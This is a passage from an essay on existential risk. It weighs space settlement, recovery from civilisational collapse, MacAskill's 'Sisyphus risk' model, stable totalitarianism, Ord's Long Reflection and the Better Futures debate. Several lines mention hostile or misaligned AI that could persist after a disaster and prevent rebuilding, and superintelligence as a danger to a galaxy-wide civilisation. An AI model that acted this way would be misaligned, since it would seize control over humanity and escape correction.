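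This is a strong objection. It leaves settlement useful against AI mainly if the AI can kill everyone on Earth but can't or won't go further. Rendall's argument is more convincing for pandemics, because a pathogen needs a carrier and many infections would become apparent during a journey of several months.

### Whether settlement would lead to war

Other critics think settling space would create new risks. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whom Rendall quotes, compares a settled Solar System to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". He suggests that giant lasers could strike across the inner Solar System about as quickly as a ballistic missile crosses the Earth. The philosopher Émile Torres argues that settlers would evolve into many species, each with its own politics and religion, and that these species would live in permanent fear of one another.

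Rendall replies that distance makes war difficult and removes reasons to fight. Bolivia and Bhutan don't go to war, presumably because they have so little to do with each other. Deudney himself accepts that nobody could strike instantly across the outer Solar System or between stars.

Ćirković replies to Torres partly by distinguishing a colony on Mars from a settled galaxy. A message to Mars takes minutes, whereas a message across the galaxy takes many thousands of years, so a colony on Mars is much less likely than a distant one to become a separate and hostile civilisation. He also argues that humans inherited aggression through natural selection, and that descendants who no longer reproduce biologically could lose it. But losing aggression would not rule out war, because two peaceful governments may still fight if each fears that the other will strike first. Ćirković admits that rival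 goals and ideologies can cause conflict, but says Torres must show that they would lead to war.

Settled worlds also face a trade-off between safety from war and safety from other disasters. Three worlds can keep their combined risk at 0.1% only if they can resettle one another, which requires them to be close enough to attack one another.

### Dangers that could cross between stars

Torres has also warned of weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that pulling the stars of the Milky Way apart would take more energy than 3,000 stars like the Sun would release if all their mass were converted to energy. But an attacker could kill the galaxy's inhabitants without moving its stars. Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) gives the example of self-replicating machines that travel from star to star and destroy any life they find.

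Stone lists ten dangers that might destroy a civilisation of any size. For each, he guesses whether it is possible and whether it would end a civilisation that had spread through the galaxy. The table shows five of them. Strange matter is a hypothetical form of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

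| Danger | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% |

If all ten pairs of guesses are right and independent, the chance that at least one of the dangers is both possible and fatal is over 99%. But little evidence supports the guesses. Stone gives vacuum decay a 50% chance of being possible, while Ćirković calls the question "pure speculation".

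More importantly, Stone argues that every settled world is another place where somebody could start such a disaster. To extend the earlier example, suppose each world has a 10% risk per century of being destroyed on its own and a 0.01% risk of starting something that destroys every world.

| Number of worlds | Risk that separate disasters destroy all of them | Risk that one world destroys all of them | Total per century |
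|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| 10 | practically zero | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | practically zero | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 9.5% | 9.5% |

With these numbers, four worlds are safest, and a thousand are nearly as dangerous as one. Sotos found the same problem with many possible attackers on Earth. The table exaggerates the danger for a large civilisation because it treats the destruction as immediate. Nothing could cross the galaxy in less than about 100,000 years, and settlers might stay ahead of a slow danger for a long time.

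One comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggests that probes flying apart at nearly the speed of light could put some of our descendants permanently beyond any shared danger. The expansion of the universe could make this possible by carrying distant galaxies out of one another's reach. Without it, a danger spreading at the speed of light would eventually catch the slower probes. According to the comment, our own group of galaxies will be cut off from the rest of the universe in 100 to 150 billion years.

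Stone thinks that humanity would need extremely effective government across the galaxy to prevent such disasters, perhaps before anyone leaves for another star. His follow-up on possible solutions, *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, uses Bentham's Bulldog's name for the problem, the "Vulnerable Universe hypothesis". Some commenters are more hopeful because they expect interstellar travel to be so slow and difficult that advanced AI will have plenty of time to design safeguards first, such as AI monitors that accompany every group of settlers. If they are right, settling space would be safe only because the monitors protected humanity.

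### Whether survivors could rebuild

Humanity could recover from a disaster on Earth even if nobody lived anywhere else. MacAskill considers a catastrophe that kills 99.9% of people and leaves eight million survivors. He puts the chance that civilisation would eventually regain today's technology at well over 95%.

Eight million survivors would be more than the whole human population before farming. If their numbers grew by 1% a year, they would reach eight billion again in about 700 years. At 0.1%, it would take about 7,000. But the survivors would probably be scattered, and some groups might be too small to last.

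Survivors would start with far more knowledge than their ancestors had. MacAskill cites research by Luisa Rodriguez suggesting that practical skills such as small-scale farming and improvising a power supply would survive reasonably well, because many people have them. Libraries all over the world hold books on medicine and engineering. Even if people forgot how to farm, they would probably work it out again, since people in several parts of the world invented farming independently. Whether industry would develop again is harder to judge, because it developed only once and then spread.

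Survivors of a collapse could take refined metal from buildings and vehicles instead of digging for ore, but earlier generations have already used much of the coal and oil that was easiest to reach. Rebuilding with wood, water power and wind might be possible but slower.

*Fruit-picking as an existential risk* criticises the assumption that because people have built a technological civilisation once, they can do it as many times as necessary. If each collapse left a 95% chance of recovery, the chance of recovering from ten in a row would be about 60%. It would be lower if each civilisation used up more of the fuel the next one needed.

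The essay defines recovery as regaining technology up to, but not beyond, the level at which a civilisation could cause its own collapse. A civilisation that has fully recovered in this sense is about to enter the dangerous period again.

### Going through the danger again

*Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* divides this path into stages. Survivors struggle to stay alive, then pass through a preindustrial and an industrial stage into another time of perils, from which they may go on to settle other planets and eventually other stars. In December 2025, MacAskill posted a simpler model that estimates how much existential risk is added by going through the time of perils again. He calls this Sisyphus risk, after the man in Greek myth who must push a boulder up a hill again every time it rolls down.

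MacAskill is concerned with disasters that happen after people have safely built superintelligent AI and that set technology back by at least 100 years. Survivors would then have to build it safely a second time. A collapse before that point would delay the danger from AI, but people would still face it only once.

Let p be the chance of an existential catastrophe during one passage through the dangerous period, and q the chance of a major setback for a civilisation that gets through. If there can be only one setback, and the second passage is as dangerous as the first, the total risk is

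p + (1 − p) × q × p

The first term is the risk of failing the first time, and the second is the chance of getting through, suffering a setback and then failing. MacAskill takes p from Ord's estimate, which he rounds to 17%, and supposes that q is 10%. The second term is then 0.83 × 0.1 × 0.17, or 1.4%, which raises the total risk from 17% to 18.4%.

If setbacks can happen again and again, each one returns humanity to where it started. Let E be the total risk from that starting point. Humanity either fails at once, with probability p, or gets through and suffers a setback, with probability (1 − p)q, after which it faces the risk E again. So E = p + (1 − p)qE, and solving for E gives

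E = p/(1 − (1 − p)q)

| Chance of a setback after each success (q) | Average number of passages | Total existential risk if p is 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 17% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 18.5% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 29% |
| 90% | 4 | 67% |

With p at 17% and q at 10%, lowering p by one percentage point reduces the total risk about six times as much as lowering q by one point. Lowering q would reduce the risk more only if q were above about 86%.

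The effect on a single danger can be much larger. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 0.1%. Suppose there is also a 5% chance that a nuclear war after the arrival of advanced AI causes a major setback, and a 10% chance that humanity then fails the second time. This adds 0.5 percentage points, bringing the total to 0.6%, six times Ord's figure.

### How dangerous the second passage would be

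MacAskill thinks present society is on course to handle AI unusually well, though he calls this a low bar. A society that emerged from a collapse would probably be more typical, and so more likely to fail. If the risk from AI were 5% the first time and 20% the second, with a 10% chance of a setback in between, having to face the risk again would add about 2 percentage points, two fifths of the original risk. However, the survivors might be more careful after such a disaster, which would lower the risk the second time.

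A commenter raised a more basic difficulty. A 17% risk might mean that each attempt to build advanced AI has a 17% chance of going wrong, or that there is a 17% chance that nobody can make such AI safe and otherwise anyone can. In the second case, people who have succeeded once know that the problem can be solved, so trying again adds no risk. The truth may lie in between. MacAskill accepted the point and concluded that it makes pandemics relatively more important, because the risk from them depends more on chance.

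The 10% chance of a setback may also be too high. Another commenter pointed out that robots and AI systems don't catch diseases or need farms, and that a few of them could preserve expertise in nearly every field. They might therefore keep civilisation going through a pandemic that killed most people. MacAskill expects the decades after such AI arrives to be less orderly. Several rival powers might control it, and it could make biological weapons cheaper before anyone had built adequate defences.

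### Whether knowledge of how to make AI safe would survive

MacAskill fears that survivors would lose most of what their ancestors knew about making AI safe. Nearly all the recorded knowledge is digital. Solid-state drives can start to lose data after a few years without power. Hard drives keep data longer, but their mechanical parts may fail after decades of disuse. Even if the files survived, people would need working computers and compatible software to use them. Much of the practical know-how has never been written down, and most of the few researchers who have it would die in a catastrophe that killed 90–99% of people.

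Some people have tried to store knowledge for longer. The GitHub Arctic Code Vault holds copies of software on film designed to last 500 to 1,000 years. MacAskill also suggests printing the main results on paper or microfilm, or etching them in metal, and keeping copies in many places. Survivors could read these with simple tools.

Matt Putz is more optimistic, because a recovering society would have strong economic reasons to study the one before it. Investors and scientists would gain enormously from knowing in advance which technologies would matter. Other commenters thought the most important ideas about AI might fit into a small book. They also thought that people who had learned to build a very capable AI would probably rediscover how to make it safe, since both tasks use many of the same methods.

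The order in which people recover knowledge also matters. If they relearned how to build powerful AI before they relearned how to make it safe, the second period of high risk could be more dangerous than the first. An archive that preserved everything equally well might not help, and could bring the danger sooner.

MacAskill draws several conclusions from his model:

- Preventing pandemics, nuclear war and other disasters that don't involve AI is more valuable than their direct extinction risk suggests. For pandemics, a 10% chance of a setback and a 10% risk the second time would add about 1 percentage point.
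- Refuges and durable archives are worth building, because they could shorten the recovery and make the second passage safer.
- Donors should consider saving some money for use after advanced AI arrives, since there may still be risks to reduce.
- One broadly trusted coalition in control of the most advanced AI may be somewhat safer than many rivals, because there would be fewer powers able to start a world war.

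He admits that a single dominant power could also become a permanent tyranny. A commenter added that trying to create one could cause the setback it was meant to prevent if other nuclear powers attacked before it gained control.

### Surviving disasters without preventing them

We can think of existential risk as the chance that a disaster happens multiplied by the chance that it is final. Settling space and recovering from collapse reduce only the second chance. If a civilisation-destroying disaster has a 20% chance of happening each century, and humanity recovers from 95% of such disasters, existential risk is 1% per century. That is a twentieth of the risk without recovery, but still 100 times Thorstad's 0.01%. Reaching 0.01% through resilience alone would require that no more than 1 in 2,000 of these disasters be final.

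Settlement has a clear advantage over recovery because people on an undamaged world keep their technology and don't have to repeat centuries of dangerous development. Recovery, however, could happen without any colonies. Ćirković accepts that refuges, food stores and protected copies of data on Earth could prolong humanity's survival, though he thinks people could do many of these things more efficiently in space.

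Neither settling space nor recovering from collapse does much for the people a disaster kills. A group of philosophers led by James Johnson-Schwartz makes this point about space settlement, whose direct beneficiaries are the settlers and their descendants. In *We the Living*, Ćirković (2026) compares their point to asking why Americans who were already free of smallpox should have cared about eradicating it elsewhere. The comparison is weak because eradication abroad also protected Americans from reinfection, whereas a colony on Mars would leave people on Earth in as much danger as before.

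Recovery also requires the cause of the disaster to go away. A pandemic eventually ends, and the smoke from a nuclear war clears within years. A hostile AI or a worldwide tyranny might persist and stop anyone from rebuilding. Recovery therefore offers little protection against misaligned AI, which accounts for more than half of the existential risk in Ord's estimate.

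## What a good long future needs besides survival

Humanity could survive for a billion years and still have a bad future. A worldwide tyranny might keep people alive as long as the Earth stays habitable, and some of the measures that would make people safest could also help a tyranny last.

### Catastrophes other than extinction

Bostrom's 2013 paper on existential risk lists three classes of existential catastrophe besides extinction. He defines them in terms of technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as anyone could achieve.

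- **Permanent stagnation:** people survive but never reach technological maturity. A world government might ban scientific research for good, for example.
- **Flawed realisation:** people reach maturity but permanently waste it. In Bostrom's example, capable machines replace humans but lack consciousness, so there is great wealth and nobody to enjoy it.
- **Subsequent ruination:** people reach maturity with good prospects and later lose them for good. A thriving civilisation might fall to hostile aliens, for example.

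Not everyone will agree that stagnation is a catastrophe. If ten billion people at a time lived well on Earth for a billion years with today's technology, about 10¹⁷ people would have good lives. Bostrom's classification treats this as a catastrophe because people could have achieved far more.

A bad period can be an existential catastrophe even if it eventually ends, provided it meets Ord's test of destroying nearly all of humanity's chances of a good future. A tyranny that lasted until an asteroid killed everyone would meet this test, but one that fell after 10,000 years and left people free to start again would not.

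Ord also sorts permanent dystopias by whether the people in them want to live that way. Rulers might force a dystopia on everyone else, or competition might push people into one that nobody wants. People might also choose one because they share a mistaken moral view.

### Why past totalitarian regimes ended

The economist Bryan Caplan examines the first possibility in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). He estimates that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He argues that they needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power, and used the rest mainly to turn ordinary, self-interested people into willing servants of their rulers.

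These regimes were short-lived, and in a preview of the chapter on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether that was inherent or just luck. His explanations suggest that a future regime could avoid most of the things that ended or softened earlier ones:

| What ended or softened the regime | Example | What could prevent this in future |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign armies defeated it | Nazi Germany in 1945, Cambodia in 1979 | Nuclear weapons, or a lack of foreign powers |
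| The leader died and milder successors took over | The Soviet Union after Stalin, China after Mao | Longer lives for leaders, or reliable tests of loyalty |
| The elite saw that freer countries were doing better | The Soviet Union in the 1980s | A world with no free countries |

These causes are connected, because a totalitarian state has to learn from freer rivals to avoid falling behind them, and this exposes its future leaders to evidence that its own system is worse. If the whole world were totalitarian, there would be no freer rivals to learn from, so future leaders would not see a better system.

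In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, Caplan said there was an 80% chance that Stalin would still be in power if his efforts to extend his life had worked. Anders Sandberg disagreed in a later 80,000 Hours episode. According to Caplan's interviewer, Sandberg's main evidence was that dictators often lose power before they die.

Caplan replied that fully totalitarian rulers are different, and that of his four main examples, only Cambodia's regime fell during its leader's lifetime. This count favors his theory because it excludes Nazi Germany, where Hitler killed himself as Soviet troops closed in, so foreign armies actually ended two of the four regimes. Nuclear weapons might have saved both, but four cases are too few to support a figure like 80%.

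Technology can also help people resist. Ord mentions the internet and encrypted messages, and thinks the balance could shift either way.

Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2008, gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, though he admits that this involves guesswork. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes his 5% as the risk of "perpetual" totalitarianism, which is a stronger claim than he made, and its own estimate of that risk is much lower.

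Caplan's estimate for totalitarianism is about 0.5% per century if spread evenly over ten centuries. Humanity might recover from most such regimes. But if one in fifty permanently destroyed humanity's prospects, totalitarianism alone would pose an existential risk of about 0.01% per century, the level that Thorstad's calculations allow for all dangers combined.

### When protection becomes the danger

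Caplan worries that fear of other catastrophes could lead to a totalitarian world government. Fascists and communists both claimed that a grave danger required great sacrifices, and a leader who warned of engineered pandemics could make the same claim with better evidence. He concludes that uniting the world against such threats may be more dangerous than the threats themselves.

That conclusion depends partly on his view that the other threats are small. Nuclear war was the only danger in the book that made him hesitate. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 has much more reason to risk a stronger government.

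Suppose other dangers pose a 2% risk per century, and worldwide monitoring would cut this to 0.2%. Suppose also that each century there is a 1% chance that somebody seizes the monitoring system and uses it to rule permanently. The total risk falls from 2% to about 1.2%, so the system is worth having if all these outcomes are equally bad. But five-sixths of the remaining risk comes from the system, and making it better at stopping attacks can't reduce that part.

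The system would do more harm than good if the chance of seizure were above 1.8% per century. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that Bostrom's proposal to strengthen global government would probably raise existential risk overall. This may be right, but nobody has measured how much risk the proposal would remove or how much it would add. 80,000 Hours thinks some increase in global cooperation is probably worthwhile and recommends looking for forms of surveillance that respect privacy and allow public oversight.

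A less extreme world government would have drawbacks too. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* lists less diversity and competition between governments, nowhere to emigrate to, and global despotism. It treats despotism as the gravest but least likely.

But safety and freedom don't always conflict. Bayesian Investor's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a review of the book containing Caplan's chapter, reports his claim that totalitarian regimes are worse at foreseeing disasters, although they may be better equipped to handle the ones they take seriously. During China's Great Leap Forward, officials who feared punishment exaggerated their harvests, and the government kept taking grain while tens of millions starved. A regime that people are afraid to correct would have trouble noticing a danger nobody had seen before.

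### Ord's plan and the long reflection

Ord proposes that humanity first reach existential security, then spend a long time working out what kind of future is best, and only then set out to achieve it. He calls the second phase the Long Reflection.

The order matters because reflection takes time. If existential risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, humanity would probably not survive a thousand years of reflection. At 0.1% per century, the same delay would reduce the future's expected value by about 1%. Waiting would then be worthwhile if reflection was likely to improve the future by more than about 1%.

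Ord wants people to be reasonably confident about their general aims before they take any step that would be hard to reverse. He doesn't expect them to stop everything else to think, or to settle every moral question. Redesigning human biology, for example, might be part of the best possible future, but doing it too early could permanently close off better options.

Hanson objects that this would take far more control than Ord suggests. Most irreversible changes come from many small choices rather than one bold decision, and preventing them for centuries would require a much more intrusive world government than preventing nuclear war would. For example, nobody decided that humanity should give up hunting and gathering, but farmers multiplied faster and took over most of the usable land.

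Ord can reply that only the boldest steps need to wait. This makes the reflection easier to enforce but doesn't prevent gradual change. If competition favours people who have more children, work harder or expand faster, their values could become dominant while others are still reflecting.

A long reflection could also become a form of control, since somebody has to decide which steps are irreversible and stop people from taking them. People may have to make a few rules permanent to keep everything else open, which MacAskill has called the lock-in paradox. Some constitutions already try this. Germany's forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity.

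This is a reasonable answer if the permanent rules cover only how people make decisions and leave open what they decide. But even a rule protecting free speech prevents futures that some people would prefer, and nobody can lawfully change it if it turns out to be a mistake.

People may also have to choose what goals to give a powerful AI, or set up worldwide policing, before they have had time to think about where this should lead. They could build AI that leaves the large questions open and might help them work through centuries of argument in a few years. But this would work only if whoever controls the AI wants an open discussion, and a government that expects to win by moving first has little reason to wait for one.

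### Surviving and flourishing

Ord's plan assumes that people who are safe and have thought carefully will probably make good use of the future. MacAskill is less confident that things would turn out well by default. In *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves roughly as much priority as making survival more likely.

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines Surviving as the chance of avoiding a future of almost no value this century, and Flourishing as the expected value of the future if humanity survives. On a scale where the best achievable future counts as 100%, the expected value of the future is Surviving multiplied by Flourishing.

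Suppose Surviving is 90% and Flourishing is 20%. The expected value is then 18% of the best achievable. Making survival certain would raise this to 20%, whereas making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 90%. An extra percentage point of Flourishing adds 0.9 points of expected value, compared with 0.2 for an extra point of Surviving.

Flourishing might already be high if many different futures were nearly as good as the best one, or if people could be relied on to reach a good one. *No Easy Eutopia* is mainly about the first possibility. According to Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, it concludes that the best future is probably a very narrow target. A rich and peaceful world could still contain one enormous wrong, as ancient Athens did with slavery. For example, its people might be free and happy but mistreat conscious machines,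 which could far outnumber them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a model in which the value of the future is the product of many factors, each between 0 and 1. A civilisation that achieves 80% of what is possible on each of ten factors gets about 11% of the value of the best future. With twenty factors, it gets about 1%.

The result depends heavily on multiplying rather than averaging, which would give the same civilisation 80%. Multiplying makes sense when one failure makes everything else worthless, as wealth would be if nobody were conscious. It makes less sense when the parts of a good life can partly compensate for each other. The answer also depends on how finely we divide the question, as with Bernard's 18 premises about AI.

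If Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, the usual estimates of existential risk may leave out the largest part of the problem, because they count a future as an existential catastrophe only if it has almost no value. By the wider definition we started with, a world stuck at 11% would be a catastrophe too. If most surviving futures are like that, Ord's estimate of 1 in 6 is far too low.

The fact that a good future needs more than survival doesn't mean people today should stop trying to prevent extinction. MacAskill thinks work on flourishing could improve the future more than preventing extinction could and gets less attention, but is probably harder to do well. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but people disagree about what the best future is. In the *Better Futures* series, MacAskill suggests work on rights for AI systems, rules for settling space and better ways of making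 collective decisions. He also includes preventing disasters short of extinction, which overlaps with ordinary work on existential risk.

### Criticism of *Better Futures*

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that MacAskill understates what follows from his own reasoning. If there are hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth only about 10⁻²⁰ of a nearly perfect one. Work on flourishing would then be astronomically more important than work on survival, even if it hardly ever succeeded. On this model, a civilisation that scored 80% on each of 200 factors would be worth about that little. Almost nobody would think such a civilisation was practically worthless, which may be a better reason to doubt the model than to accept the conclusion.

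The same essay points out that multiplying factors between 0 and 1 can never produce a future worse than extinction. Such a future could happen if, for example, people spread suffering wild animals across the universe. Suppose a surviving civilisation has a 90% chance of a future worth 30% of the best and a 10% chance of one as bad as the best is good. Its expected value is 17%. If those chances are 75% and 25% instead, the expected value is −2.5%, and making survival more likely would do harm on average.

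Few people would accept that conclusion based on guesses like these. But anyone who thinks terrible futures are a serious possibility has a strong reason to work on preventing them, whether or not existential risk falls.

### Keeping a safe future open to correction

The proposals above can be combined into a set of conditions for a safe future in which people can still correct their mistakes. Meeting nearly any one of these conditions makes another harder to meet.

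| Condition | Who argues for it | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities can detect and stop catastrophic attacks | Bostrom | Privacy, and people's ability to organise against a bad government |
| There are several independent societies | Caplan, Cato Institute | Preventing wars and enforcing rules everywhere |
| People are free to criticise and investigate | Caplan | Keeping dangerous knowledge secret |
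| Irreversible steps wait until people have thought about them | Ord | The freedom of people who want to go ahead now |
| The public can oversee whoever runs the safeguards | 80,000 Hours | Secrecy and quick action in an emergency |

The conflict between lasting protection and the freedom to change it is especially hard to avoid. If people vote every 25 years on whether to keep a vital safeguard, with a 1% chance each time of wrongly abolishing it, the safeguard has about a 50% chance of lasting 1,700 years. Making it permanent would prevent them from abolishing it if it became a tool of oppression.

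How severe these conflicts are depends on which technologies turn out to be possible. If a dangerous weapon requires rare materials or specialised equipment, as nuclear weapons do, governments can monitor those and leave most people alone. Countries can inspect one another without merging. If anyone could make the weapon at home, as with the bomb Bostrom imagines, narrow monitoring would not be enough, and people might have to choose between a serious risk of catastrophe and a level of surveillance that a tyrant could use to rule permanently.
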